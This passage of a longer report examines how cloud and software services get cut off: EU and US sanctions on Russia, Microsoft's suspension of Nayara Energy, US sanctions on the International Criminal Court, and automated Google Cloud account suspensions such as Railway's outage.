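- **Enterprise management.** This is software that runs a company's accounts, orders, customer records, supply chain or similar processes.
- **Industrial design and manufacture.** An engineer might use such software to draw a machine part or plan a building.

Latham & Watkins' *EU Tightens Restrictions on Professional Services and Business Critical Software for Russia* adds that the ban covers programs customers use over the internet as well as copies they install. A factory with a design program installed on its own computers can usually keep using it for a while without updates, but a factory that uses the same program as a cloud service loses it when the supplier ends the service.

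EU law could bind Microsoft, an American company, because it sold through an Irish subsidiary, which has to obey the EU. According to OFAC's account of the earlier violations, that subsidiary supplied the licenses and billed the Russian resellers.

In March 2024, Microsoft wrote to Russian customers that it had to end the affected subscriptions by March 20. The customers would lose the services and "any data stored in them", whereas Azure usually leaves customers with read-only access. Softline, a large Russian distributor of Microsoft products, published the letter less than two weeks before the deadline and shared a similar one from Amazon. AWS told The Record only that it had taken no new Russian customers since March 2022.

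BleepingComputer (2024) reported that the Russian news agency TASS had compiled a list of more than 50 affected products, including Azure, the spreadsheet program Excel, the meeting software Teams, the file store OneDrive and even development kits for Media Player. Microsoft's Power BI, which analyzes business data, clearly falls under the ban, but it is hard to see how a file store or a meeting program does.

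Bundling may explain part of this. Microsoft's letter referred to "subscriptions or bundled services", so a harmless program might have been listed because Microsoft sold it with a banned one. The EU also banned "typical components" of enterprise software, which a cautious lawyer could interpret very broadly. Either way, a Russian company that used Microsoft's services only for files and meetings faced a cutoff over software it may never have opened. Individual customers were not affected.

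Microsoft missed its own deadline by months. Softline first said that Microsoft had agreed to wait until the end of March so customers could copy their data and set up replacements. On July 19, Softline announced that "rolling shutdowns" had begun the previous evening, 120 days after the date in the letter. Microsoft had left room for delay by mentioning a possible authorization from EU regulators, but it did not answer reporters' questions about the timing.

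Most of this chronology comes from Softline, which was also selling Russian replacements for the software and so had a reason to make the danger sound urgent. Several other Russian technology companies told Forbes Russia that they had received Microsoft's warning, so the letters were real. Softline would also have gained little by inventing the July shutdowns, because its customers could see whether their services worked.

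### The American rule

The United States followed with its own ban when OFAC issued its *Determination Pursuant to Section 1(a)(ii) of Executive Order 14071* on June 12, 2024. The ban took effect on September 12 and prohibits Americans from supplying anyone in Russia with information technology consulting or design, or with support and cloud services for enterprise management and design software. A related Commerce Department rule on exporting the software itself took effect four days later, according to Willkie (2024). The aim was to disrupt the Russian defense industry's reliance on Western computer systems.

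OFAC (2024) published examples of what the rule means for customers in Russia:

| Service | Customer | US rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud subscription to software that runs a company's operations | Company | Banned |
| Patch to fix a bug in a computer-aided design program | Company | Banned |
| Custom-made software for internal use | Company | Banned |
| Cloud subscription to electronic health records software | Company | Allowed |
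| Internet access and domain name services | Company | Allowed |
| Free online email, spreadsheets and documents | Company or individual | Allowed |
| Support for a publicly available online spreadsheet | Individual | Allowed |

The general bans on dealing with blocked customers still apply. Some of the allowed services may also need the Commerce Department's permission. The rule exempts Russian subsidiaries of American companies and services that help a foreign-owned business leave Russia.

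The boundaries are hard for a provider to enforce. A Turkish subsidiary of a Russian construction company may use American building software through the cloud if it does not pass the service on to its parent in Moscow. The provider would have to know whether people in Moscow log in with the subsidiary's accounts. It can check where connections come from, but users can hide their location with a virtual private network.

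The American rule covers cloud services for particular kinds of software and does not mention plain computing power, so renting a virtual machine to a Russian retailer to host a website does not obviously break it. If the retailer installs accounting software on that machine and asks the provider for help with it, the provider may be breaking the law. Providers generally avoid looking inside customers' machines, so the safe policy is to refuse Russian companies altogether, as AWS already did with new Russian customers.

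The EU later restricted access to computing power directly in its nineteenth sanctions package, which the European Commission's *EU adopts 19th package of sanctions against Russia* (2025) announced on October 23, 2025. Under a ban that took effect on November 25, EU suppliers may not give the Russian government or Russian entities access to AI models, to platforms for training or running them, or to high-performance computing, including machines with graphics processors, according to Mondaq's *EU Adopts 19th Sanctions Package Against Russia*. This rule is much easier for providers to follow than one about accounting software, because they don't need to find out what the customer is computing. The same package requires European suppliers to get permission before providing any service to the Russian government, according to the law firm Ashurst.

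### How much did Russia lose?

The withdrawals caused Russian companies a lot of work, but many had ways around them. The Record reported that government agencies and large corporations were buying banned foreign technology through intermediaries in other countries. Cisco network equipment was still arriving through resellers in Asia and Turkey a year after the company left. BleepingComputer reported that many organizations had bought their Microsoft subscriptions through foreign accounts. A provider that checks only billing addresses would miss these organizations, and much the same weakness led to Microsoft's settlement.

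Russian suppliers gained customers from the cutoff. Softline recommended its own package, services from the social media company VK, and Yandex 360, an office suite from Russia's largest search company. Switching took time because file formats and fonts differ and some companies had to rebuild whole systems. Alexey Smirnov, whose company makes a Russian operating system, called it "short-sighted" to have stored data with Microsoft. He was promoting his own product, but the warning about data in Microsoft's letter suggests he had a point.

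Specialized software was harder to replace than email. In banking, Russia had nothing comparable to some products from Oracle and the German company SAP. Two years after the invasion, large banks asked the government to delay the required switch to domestic technology until 2027, which suggests they expected to need foreign systems for about three more years, with or without support from the companies that made them. FinIntegrity describes Russia as also particularly dependent on Western software for making military equipment and extracting energy.

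The EU tightened its sanctions again on April 23, 2026, when it adopted its twentieth package. The package created a blacklist of Russian companies that use intellectual property or trade secrets connected with European firms' Russian businesses, according to Lidings' *EU Intellectual Property Sanctions Under the 20th Package*. European companies may not deal with companies on the blacklist. Once a supplier has left Russia, it has few other ways to stop a Russian company from using what it left behind. Exceptions to the American rules still let ordinary Russians use free American email and document services.

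### Nayara Energy

Sanctions on Russia also caused an Indian company, Nayara Energy, to lose access to its email. Nayara runs India's third-biggest refinery, at Vadinar in Gujarat, and more than 6,000 filling stations, and has about 8 percent of the country's refining capacity. The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13 percent of Nayara, and an investment group with Russian backing owns another 49.13 percent.

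The EU put Nayara on its sanctions list on July 18, 2025. By July 28 Microsoft had suspended the company's services, and employees could not reach their email or company files. S&P Global (2025) reported that Nayara was suing Microsoft in the Delhi High Court for an order to restore them. In the meantime, staff used email from Rediff, an Indian company. Nayara had also cut back refining, but according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy*, that was because it ran short of fuel storage and shipowners wanted to end their contracts.

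WorldECR's *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner sues Microsoft over service suspension* (2025) reports Nayara's complaint that Microsoft had acted on its own reading of European sanctions, and that neither American nor Indian law required a cutoff. Nayara also said Microsoft had given no notice and was withholding Nayara's data. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of* (2025) adds that Nayara had bought the services from Microsoft's Indian subsidiary, with fully paid licenses.

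The court notified Microsoft of the case on Monday, July 28. At 10 a.m. on Wednesday, just before the hearing, Microsoft restored all of Nayara's services. It said it was committed to its customers in India and was in "ongoing discussions" with the EU about keeping the service going. Nayara fared much better than Parler, which waited ten days in 2021 before judges refused it a similar order.

The judge recorded that Nayara's immediate problem was over, told Microsoft to deal with any further concerns, and left Nayara free to return to court if the trouble came back, but did not rule on whether Microsoft had been entitled to suspend the service. Nayara said the court had closed the case in its favor, and the headline of WorldECR's *Indian court rules for sanctioned refiner in Microsoft services dispute* (2025) also makes the outcome sound like a judgment.

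Nayara was probably right about American law as far as Rosneft's stake was concerned. Under the 50 percent rule, a holding of 49.13 percent does not block a company, even if the holder is blocked. It is less clear whether EU law applied. An American company selling through an Indian subsidiary to an Indian refinery looks well outside its reach, but Microsoft has a large European business, and its Irish company had supplied the licenses in Russia. If European staff, subsidiaries or data centers helped to deliver Nayara's email, Microsoft had some reason to worry. It has not said whether they did.

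Microsoft probably did not think the law required the cutoff, because it reversed its decision so quickly. If EU law clearly prohibited the service, Microsoft was breaking it from Wednesday morning, unless European officials had privately reassured it. More likely, the law was unclear and Microsoft was avoiding whichever risk seemed greater that day. Cutting Nayara off was the cautious choice while the only threat was a European penalty, but reconnecting it became safer with an Indian court about to hear the case and an Indian government that says it does not recognize unilateral sanctions.

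Nayara had a national government's support and supplied a noticeable share of India's fuel. A small Indian exporter on the same EU sanctions list could file the same petition, but Microsoft would have much less reason to settle quickly.

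## Could the United States cut off Europe's cloud services?

Microsoft suspended Nayara because of European sanctions, but many Europeans worry more about American ones. They fear a "kill switch", an order from the US government that would make American companies turn off services for customers in Europe. The United States has not cut off an allied country's cloud services, but it has sanctioned the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. The effects on the court's staff and computers are the best available evidence of how a wider cutoff might work.

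### The prosecutor's email

The ICC tries people accused of genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. The United States and Israel are not among its 125 member countries. In November 2024 its judges issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defense minister, Yoav Gallant. On February 6, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14203, which allows sanctions on people who help the court pursue Americans or citizens of American allies without their countries' consent. The Treasury sanctioned Karim Khan, the court's chief prosecutor at the time, under the order.

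Khan then lost his Microsoft email account, and the Associated Press reported in May 2025 that Microsoft had blocked it. Microsoft responded, according to Finansavisen's *Europa bekymret* (2025), that it had been in contact with the court since February, throughout the process that led to the official's "disconnection", and that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court.

Both versions could be true, since Khan could lose his account while the rest of the court kept working. It is unclear who disconnected him. According to Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC*, Microsoft would not explain what it meant by "disconnection", and the court would not answer questions. Court staff may have removed the account after Microsoft told them that it could no longer serve Khan. Techzine also cites a German magazine's report that Microsoft's lawyers later took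 a new view, that Microsoft only supplies a platform and customers decide which employees may use it. Microsoft would therefore no longer intervene in a similar case, which suggests that it did intervene in this one.

In November 2026 an executive at T-Systems, a German company that sells an alternative to American clouds, spoke of the court's temporary loss of Microsoft services as if the whole court had gone offline, although the original report concerned only one man, who moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

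Judges sanctioned later lost much more than email. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian, said that her Dutch and Canadian credit cards stopped working and that she began to lose access to Amazon and Google, according to Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty*. Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, also stopped responding to her. Nicolas Guillou, who is French, cannot use any Visa or Mastercard card, or order online if an American company handles part of the sale.

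Some of these refusals may go beyond what the sanctions require. The US rules permit certain transactions in software for personal use, and they do not directly bind a Dutch bank that deals in euros. But Visa and Mastercard are American, and a bank earns too little from one judge's card to risk causing either company to break the sanctions.

As of October 2026, the State Department counted 17 "persons" under these sanctions, probably 13 current and former court staff, a United Nations expert and three Palestinian rights groups. The court's president, Tomoko Akane, was added to the list on August 18, according to OFAC's *International Criminal Court-related Designations; Venezuela-related Designation* (2026).

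The court has replaced Microsoft's office programs with openDesk, a German-made package of open-source software, which anyone may run and modify. In September 2026 several outlets reported that Microsoft had ended its cooperation with the court. Aliyeva, in *Microsoft ends cooperation with ICC*, traces the claim to TASS, the Russian state news agency, which quoted one defense lawyer, Geert-Jan Knoops. Neither Microsoft nor the court seems to have confirmed it. Knoops may have been describing the move to openDesk, since a lawyer whose files had been moved would not necessarily know which side had ended the old arrangement.

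### Two licenses, one deadline

On October 9, 2026, the United States put the court itself on the sanctions list. American companies would have had to stop serving the court that day if OFAC had not issued four general licenses at the same time. One covers pensions, and another the care of nine detainees. According to the National Law Review's summary, the court's ability to keep its offices and computers running depends on the other two.

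| | General License 13 | General License 14 |
|---|---|---|
| What it permits | Maintaining or winding down operations and contracts, including salaries, member countries' contributions, rent, insurance and routine commercial services | Telecommunications, internet services, business software such as payroll, cybersecurity, data storage, backup and related cloud services |
| When it ends | 12:01 a.m. US Eastern time on April 7, 2027 | No stated end date |
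| What it leaves out | People and groups designated in their own right | The same people and groups, and exports that US export controls restrict |

General License 13 sets a deadline for the court's landlord and insurer, if they are American, but not for its cloud provider. Some reports wrongly give the impression that American technology companies must stop serving the court by April.

General License 14 still leaves the court exposed. It allows American companies to serve the court but does not require them to, so a provider worried about the risk could leave. OFAC can also withdraw or narrow the license. And because the license does not cover people who are sanctioned individually, an American email provider could serve most of the court's roughly 900 employees but not its president. The court would face Khan's problem again with each sanctioned judge, which is a good reason to use software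 that no American company runs.

The court also has to pay for its services, and permission to buy storage from an American company is of little use if no bank will process the payment. Banking is the court's most pressing problem, according to Infokava's *ICC under US sanctions*. Diplomats have discussed asking the European Central Bank to handle the court's money, with a solution by mid-February.

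Peter Harrell, a sanctions specialist at Georgetown University, thinks the US government spared cloud and software services to protect American technology companies. Cybernews quotes him calling General License 14 "a win for the US tech sector". He reads it as an attempt to avoid strengthening the case of Europeans who want to stop using American technology. The State Department's fact sheet, which Tulsa Today's *International Criminal Court Sanctions* (2026) reproduces, partly supports him, since it describes all four licenses as protecting "U.S. interests". Still, the court needed a license only because its designation would otherwise have cut it off.

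### The ultimatum and the lawsuits

The State Department says the 180-day license gives the court's member countries time to address American objections, and that it may adjust the license depending on their progress. Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026) calls this an ultimatum. *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (van den Berg, 2026) reports that the United States wants the court to prosecute only nationals of its member countries. The United States also objects to the court prosecuting sitting leaders of other countries.

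The member countries began their annual meeting in The Hague on November 30, and diplomats did not expect them to agree on reforms there. A formal reform would require amending the court's founding treaty, which two-thirds of them would have to approve before countries could ratify the change. According to Infokava, a vote could come in December 2027 at the earliest, eight months after General License 13 ends. The court has prepared for a cutoff by paying part of its staff's 2026 salaries in advance, and Japan, its largest contributor, has paid early.

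Three judges, including Prost, sued the US government in June 2026 over the sanctions against them, which they called "tantamount to the financial death penalty". On November 23, Judge Jesse Furman in New York refused to block the sanctions while the case continues and dismissed every claim but one, according to Fredly (2026), *Judge Refuses To Block Trump's Sanctions On ICC Judges*. The surviving claim is that Secretary of State Marco Rubio designated the judges arbitrarily. Furman wrote that the sanctions were a sharp departure from American tradition, but one "that this court is not free to second-guess", according to JNS's *International Criminal Court judges lose bid to block Trump sanctions*.

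On the same day, Furman ruled for two advocacy groups that wanted to send evidence to the ICC. The government may not enforce its ban on services against anyone who provides "speech-based services", according to Common Dreams' *'Landmark' Ruling Bars Trump From Punishing Americans Who Work With ICC*. The ruling protects an American who writes a legal brief for the ICC. A company that rents storage to a sanctioned judge would have a much weaker argument, because its service is mostly commercial.

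### Which powers could order a wider cutoff?

The law behind the ICC sanctions, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, lets a president who declares a national emergency over a foreign threat block dealings with foreign people and organizations. A president could use it in the same way against a European ministry, bank or company. The target could sue, but Furman's ruling suggests that American courts would defer to the president, especially at the start of a case, when a cutoff does the most damage. In principle the president could also ban dealings with a whole country, as the United States does with Iran.

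Export controls are the other obvious power. On June 12, 2026, the Trump administration used them to bar foreign nationals from Mythos and Fable, the most advanced models of the AI company Anthropic, on national security grounds. Anthropic suspended access to the models worldwide. The government lifted the ban later that month, according to The Straits Times' *Marco Rubio tells diplomats to play down talk of American tech*. The ban covered AI models, not ordinary storage or servers, but it showed that an American company would obey such an order almost at once, and that the order could apply to allies as well as rivals.

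The CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law that often comes up in discussions of the kill switch, lets US authorities demand data from companies under American jurisdiction, wherever the companies store it. A European hospital might reasonably worry about that, but the law does not let anyone order a provider to stop serving the hospital.

An American official could also ask a provider to cut off service without a legal order. In 2010, AWS stopped hosting WikiLeaks within days of hearing from a senator's office, and no court could have reviewed the request because it had no legal force.

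### What would stop working?

A provider could obey an order to cut off a European customer without touching its buildings in Europe. Staff in the United States could probably disable a European ministry's account with the same tools they use to suspend customers who don't pay. The ministry's files would still be on disks in Frankfurt or Dublin, but nobody there could open them without the provider's systems. Local police could stop someone from removing the disks, but they could not restore the ministry's access.

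A milder order might forbid American companies to supply software, updates and support, without requiring them to disable anything. European data centers might then run for weeks or months with local staff. Customers could probably still reach their stored files, as they can when Azure's management system is down, but they could not add new machines. Security holes would go unrepaired and become more dangerous as attackers learned about them.

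An American provider's European subsidiary might be free to keep operating, because most American sanctions do not directly bind a separate company incorporated in, for example, Ireland. But its American parent could not help it, and the subsidiary would probably lack the engineers and source code to run the service alone.

### What would American companies lose?

European companies spend €264 billion a year on American cloud services and software, according to an estimate by the consultancy Asterès cited in 72news.ru's *Банки Европы и Азии решили вернуть данные клиентов из американских облаков* (2026). Microsoft gets about a quarter of its revenue from European customers, and the three big American providers have about 70 percent of Europe's cloud market.

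Even a short cutoff of one large European country would frighten customers everywhere, even in countries on good terms with the United States, and American providers might never recover the lost revenue. They would therefore lobby hard against a cutoff. In the short run, though, Europe would suffer more, because companies can withstand a temporary loss of sales more easily than hospitals and tax offices can work without computers.

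These costs do little to protect a small target. If the court paid an American provider €100 a month for each of its 900 employees, a generous guess, the provider would receive just over €1 million a year. No company would defy its own government over so little. The lost sales would not have stopped the US government from cutting off the court's cloud services, but the danger of alarming other European customers apparently did.

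### How likely is it?

There seems to be no credible estimate of the odds of a cutoff, and most people who discuss them have an interest in the answer. In a cable dated July 16, 2026, Rubio told American diplomats to push back against kill-switch talk and to promote American AI products. His talking points included the line "There is no government 'magic button'". Christophe Grudler, a member of the European Parliament who was calling for European independence in technology, said the Anthropic episode showed that the United States holds "a real 'kill-switch'" and is willing to use it.

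TechRadar's *75% of European businesses fear a US tech kill switch* reported in August 2026 on a survey in which three in four European businesses feared a kill switch as much as ransomware, software that criminals use to lock a victim's files for money. Ransomware attacks are common, so the survey is better evidence of worry than of risk. The Bank of France, whose view carries more weight because it has nothing to sell, does not rule out a remote cutoff by the US government, although central banks plan for many things that never happen.

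The likelihood of a cutoff depends mainly on the size of the target. Cutting off a whole allied country looks very unlikely, because it would cost American companies a great deal of money and permanently drive customers to their competitors. The United States would have to be in something close to open conflict with that country, in which case lost software sales would be a minor concern.

Specific people and organizations are already being cut off. In August 2026 the State Department designated Autistici/Inventati, an Italian collective that hosts websites and email, as a terrorist organization, accusing it of running infrastructure for violent far-left groups. Italy does not list the collective as a terrorist organization. The collective lost its PayPal account, its internet domain and its account at an Italian bank, and announced within days that it was closing. It had no general license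 to ease the effects of the designation and no member countries to complain on its behalf.

A European ministry, regulator or large company falls between these extremes. The US government has shown how it could pressure such a target, by combining a designation that would stop everything with a temporary license that delays the effect while talks go on. In *The US administration may see the ICC as an institutional pilot*, an interview by Anderson (2026), the legal scholar Benjamin Thorne suggests that the court may be a trial run. If so, the US government could benefit from threatening a cutoff even if it never carried one out.

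### The blocking statute

The European Union's main legal answer is the blocking statute, a 1996 regulation adopted in response to American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. European people and companies may not comply, directly or indirectly, with the foreign laws listed in its annex, and European courts must ignore foreign judgments based on those laws. The European Commission expanded the annex in 2018, after the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran.

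Executive Order 14203 is not in the statute's annex, and the Commission has argued for months about adding it. A spokesperson said on October 19 that the option "remains on the table". The next day, the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, told the European Parliament that the EU would have "one chance" with the statute and had to use it correctly, according to UNN's *Kallas paused the confrontation with Trump over U.S. sanctions*. Nearly 60 members of the parliament wanted the Commission to act immediately. The Coalition for the International Criminal Court's *Open Letter to the European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2026) also called for immediate action and warned of the risks to European banks, insurers and technology companies that serve the court. The court's registrar, Osvaldo Zavala Giler, complained that a "lack of clarity" from Brussels left companies uncertain,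 according to Faggionato's *A top ICC official urges the European Commission to act* (2026).

The Commission has since published a notice that European companies should keep serving the court. On December 4 the justice commissioner, Michael McGrath, would not say whether the Commission would activate the statute, according to Anews' *EU Comission prepares for all scenarios to protect ICC amid US sanctions* (2026).

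The statute's record makes Kallas's caution easier to understand. A Dutch bank that obeyed American sanctions might have to pay a European fine, but defying them could cut it off from the system that clears dollar payments. IO+'s *New U.S. sanctions against the ICC threaten European sovereignty* (2026) argues that a bank will rarely find the fine the greater danger. *Defending Justice* (2025), a legal brief by the Palestinian rights group Al-Haq, concedes that European countries have applied the statute little and in different ways. Al-Haq had reason to present the statute as strong, because it wanted to use it to protect the court's proceedings over Israel's conduct.

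The statute also lets the Commission exempt companies. The Commission allowed Clearstream, a German company that holds securities for banks, to comply with American sanctions on Iran. An Iranian bank's Munich branch, whose securities Clearstream was holding, sued to overturn the permission. The EU's General Court dismissed the case in December 2025, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *General Court of the EU Issues Blocking Statute Decision* (2025).

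The statute would bind Microsoft's Irish subsidiary but not Microsoft itself, so an American order would force the group to break either American or European law. Microsoft would probably obey the American government, which can imprison its executives, and ask the Commission for an exemption like Clearstream's. Adding the order to the annex might still help a little, for example by giving a European software company a legal reason to refuse when its American supplier asks it to drop the court as a customer.

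### Microsoft's promise

At the end of April 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, promised to resist any order to suspend cloud services in Europe. Microsoft said its contracts with European governments and the European Commission would include a binding clause under which it could go to court if another government ordered a suspension.

Microsoft's promise to sue might deter an administration that didn't want a long public fight with the company's excellent lawyers. But Microsoft would have to comply with an order during the case unless a judge suspended it, and the ICC judges have just failed to get a judge to suspend the order against them. The clause also covers only governments and the Commission, so it would not help an ordinary European company, and it may not cover the ICC either.

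The view reportedly held by Microsoft's lawyers might be more useful to someone in Khan's position, since it would leave decisions about individual employees to the customer. But it is legally risky, because the sanctions ban services "for the benefit of" a designated person. An OFAC official might well think that hosting a judge's email benefits the judge, whoever created the account. No court seems to have ruled on this.

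### Clouds with European owners or staff

Governments also buy "sovereign" clouds, a loose term for services that are supposed to stay under local control. American companies own some of these, including the AWS European Sovereign Cloud, which keeps its operations in Europe. This helps against a US demand that depends on American staff having access to the system, but Amazon still owns the service, and the US government could order Amazon to close it.

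A joint venture puts more distance between the customer and the US government. S3NS, a venture between Google Cloud and the French defense company Thales, runs Google's technology in France and holds SecNumCloud, a French security certificate for handling sensitive data. If Google had to withdraw, S3NS could presumably keep its machines running for a time, but it would depend on Google for new software and repairs. Berro and Ersen report in *Europes cloud sovereignty push gains ground, but US hyperscalers remain dominant* that governments now ask bidders more often who operates the system, who holds the encryption keys and how a customer could leave.

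European providers such as Germany's StackIT and France's Scaleway have no American parent that must obey such an order. In April 2026 the European Commission awarded sovereign-cloud contracts worth up to €180 million over six years to four groups led by European providers. One of the groups uses S3NS. The Dutch government has signed a framework agreement with StackIT, and the Dutch central bank has moved some of its data to StackIT's owner, Schwarz Digits.

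The Commission's contracts, meant to reduce dependence on American providers, come to at most €30 million a year, about what European companies spend on American cloud services and software in one hour. Nextcloud, which makes an alternative to Microsoft's office programs, says demand has grown about fivefold since Trump returned to office, and T-Systems reports a fourfold increase for its sovereign cloud since mid-2025. Both figures come from the sellers, and the growth may have started from a small base. The cost of moving keeps many customers with their current providers.

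The United States also has power over European-owned providers. It can sanction a foreign company for giving "technological support" to someone under sanctions, and Autistici/Inventati was entirely Italian. European cloud providers probably also buy American chips and software. Their customers are much safer from an order aimed at Microsoft or Amazon than from one aimed at the provider itself.

### The proposed EU law

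On June 3, 2026, the European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act as part of a package on technological sovereignty. The act would sort cloud services into four tiers by how free they are from foreign control, mainly for sensitive government work. Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) reports that American companies could not satisfy the scheme because the CLOUD Act still applies to them. The act was still a proposal in late November, although some articles say the EU has adopted the package. The European Parliament and the member countries still have to agree on it, and Rubio has told American diplomats to oppose such measures.

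If passed as proposed, the act would give European providers steady government customers, and ministries might be able to switch to those providers in a crisis. It would do much less for private companies, which buy most of Europe's cloud services and could keep buying them from AWS.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Europe Doesn't Need to Decouple From US Tech* suggests the more modest goal of being able to leave American providers if necessary. A ministry could keep using Microsoft while maintaining a current copy of its files elsewhere and a tested way to run its email without Microsoft. This would cost far less than rebuilding everything on European systems. It would also help in emergencies unrelated to sanctions, such as the Iranian attacks on AWS facilities in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates.

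## What notice, explanation and appeal does a customer get?

The International Criminal Court got six months to prepare for the end of one of its licenses. Most customers who lose a cloud service get far less, and some find out from their own monitoring alarms. Railway, an American company that runs other companies' code, found out that way on May 19, 2026, when Google Cloud suspended its account in an automated sweep. Railway's services took about eight hours to recover.

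### Railway's eight hours

Railway pays Google about $2 million a month, according to The Stack (2026). Khanduri and De Arkland (2026), in *Incident Report*, Railway's own account of the outage, give this timeline:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:10, May 19 | Railway's monitoring detects failures |
| 22:19 | Railway finds that Google has suspended its account |
| 22:22 | Railway files an urgent ticket and involves its account manager at Google |
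| 22:29 | Google restores access, but all the machines are stopped and the disks are unreachable |
| 22:35 | Railway's services outside Google begin to fail |
| 23:54 | All the disks are ready |
| 01:38, May 20 | The network works again |
| 04:00 | Customers can log in and manage their services |
| 06:14 | Railway considers the outage over |

The report puts the suspension at 22:20, which is probably wrong because Railway had identified it as the cause a minute earlier. If Google acted at about 22:10, it corrected its mistake in 19 minutes. Railway spent the other seven and three-quarter hours getting its systems running, because restoring the account did not restart the machines, disks or network.

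Railway's own design made the damage worse. Its machines at AWS and its own hardware kept running, but the directory used to route incoming traffic to them was at Google. Once the network's temporary copies of that directory expired, nobody could reach the machines. Railway's three million users also could not retrieve their database backups, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026). Railway took full responsibility for the design and said it would keep Google only as a backup for its core network.

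The two sides disagree about whether Google gave any warning. Khanduri and De Arkland wrote that Google contacted no individual customers before the sweep, which affected many accounts. TechRadar's *'We are livid and still trying to get all the details'* (2026) reports, without naming its source, that Google had noticed a surge in abuse, especially cryptocurrency mining, and had warned the affected users that they might be locked out. Both could be true if Google warned the accounts where it had seen mining and then suspended a larger group.

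Railway's version deserves more weight, because Railway gave it under its own name and Google could have refuted it by producing the warning. Railway's account is not entirely consistent, though. It complained that Google took nearly an hour to engage, but its own timeline shows that access was restored seven minutes after the urgent ticket. The complaint may refer to the technical help Railway needed afterward.

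Google had given no public reason for the suspension when InfoQ reported on it, and the closest thing to an explanation is the unattributed remarks to TechRadar. By contrast, when a data center in the Netherlands overheated in July 2026, affecting a few dozen customers, Google Cloud (2026) published a minute-by-minute account in its incident log, including the three-millisecond voltage drop that started the failure. As of August, the same log seems to have no entry for the May sweep. Google apparently treats a suspension as a decision about a customer rather than an outage, even when it is a mistake that takes thousands of services offline.

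### A pension fund's missing systems

In 2024, Google gave a much fuller explanation to UniSuper, an Australian pension fund that had about 615,000 members and managed A$124 billion, according to Capital Brief. The fund's services failed on May 3. Five days later, UniSuper (2024) published a joint statement with Google in which Google's cloud chief, Thomas Kurian, confirmed that a configuration mistake had led to the deletion of the fund's private cloud.

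Google Cloud published its full report, *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024), on May 24. In early 2023, Google staff had used an internal tool to set up one of UniSuper's private clouds and left one field blank. The tool filled in a one-year term that nobody knew about. When the year ended, Google's system automatically deleted the private cloud.

UniSuper got no notice because the deletion was Google's mistake, and Google's system sent notices only when a customer asked for a deletion. Google had designed the notices to catch customers' mistakes and had not thought to send them for deletions it caused itself.

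According to Google, the mistake deleted one of UniSuper's several private clouds, though some reports claimed it had destroyed everything UniSuper rented from Google. Google said UniSuper's backups in its ordinary storage survived. The two companies worked around the clock for days to rebuild the systems, using those backups and other firms' backup software. IT Brew (2024) reported that services were fully restored as of May 15, 12 days after they failed.

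UniSuper's outage lasted far longer than Railway's, but UniSuper learned why it happened. Google also withdrew the tool that caused it and checked its other private clouds for the same fault. Railway has received no comparable assurance, at least in public, that a later sweep will not cut it off again.

### The developer who lost a Google account

In late November 2026 a developer named Noah posted a picture of a notice that Google had disabled his account. He had been trying to use Antigravity, Google's AI coding tool, which had asked him to verify his identity. Millions of people saw the post, and many developers concluded that they could lose their email, photos and cloud projects for breaking the rules of one Google tool.

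*A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reported that Google called the suspension of Noah's account "a mistake on our part", caused by software that looks for hijacked accounts, and said it had nothing to do with AI. Noah, a support engineer at Railway, also said that it was not directly linked to Antigravity. He suspected that Google's software had reacted because he had revived a long-idle account for a free trial, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Calls Google Account Suspensions a 'Four-Alarm Fire'* (2026). Noah did get a notice with an explanation, but the explanation was wrong. It said he had probably created the account to use with others in breach of Google's policies.

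Google restored the account within a day. It also changed Antigravity's terms, which had allowed it to suspend a user's "Antigravity and/or Gemini CLI accounts". Under the new wording, quoted in *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy* (Sharma, 2026), a user who violates the terms can lose access to Antigravity and can appeal, but the violation does not affect the rest of their Google account.

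The promise covers only part of the worry that prompted it. NDTV Profit's *Can Gemini Or Antigravity Policy Violation Affect Your Entire Google Account?* notes that under Google's general policy on generative AI, repeated violations can still lead to restrictions on the whole account. Cloud accounts are a separate matter. In *Urgent* (2026), a post on Google's developer forum, a customer described losing access to an entire cloud account in March after software flagged one project connected to AI Studio, a Google AI tool. The customer's story is unconfirmed, but it describes the chain of events that the developers feared.

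### How an appeal works in practice

After a suspension, a Google Cloud customer fills in a form describing the project and any steps taken to fix the problem. A staff member reviews it, and Google has told customers to expect an answer within two business days in most cases. In May 2026, 12 days before the Railway sweep, ErikaB (2026), a community manager at Google, acknowledged a rise in posts about suspensions and waits of up to three weeks. In *Default Gemini Project suspended* (2026), a paying customer who was promised an answer within two days reported waiting more than three weeks and getting no reply to two follow-up emails.

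The hypothetical software company that lost $500,000 in a week offline would lose $1.5 million if it waited three weeks for a reply.

A customer also needs to know what problem its appeal must address. In *Project Suspended for “Hijacked Resources”*, a company complained that Google had not told it which passwords, keys or machines were involved. Without those details, an honest customer can hardly show that it has fixed the problem. Google advises customers to include everything in the first appeal, because incomplete appeals take longer.

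Andrew Ayer, who runs a small company called SSLMate, got no email when Google first suspended his account in 2024 and never learned the reason, according to his post *Google Just Suspended My Company's Google Cloud Account for the Third Time* (agwa.name, 2025). Google's support staff asked him to write from the email address tied to the account, but Google had disabled that address, so his message bounced. They also asked for his projects' identification numbers, which he could see only by logging in to the locked account.

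In autumn 2025 Google suspended SSLMate on two successive Fridays. It lifted the first suspension before Ayer had done anything, but emailed him that it had reinstated his projects based on information he had provided. He appealed the second. Two days later Google had not answered the appeal, but it sent him an automated email saying it had now suspended all of SSLMate's access to Google Cloud. It restored most of his projects the next day, shortly after his blog post reached the front page of Hacker News, a popular forum for programmers.

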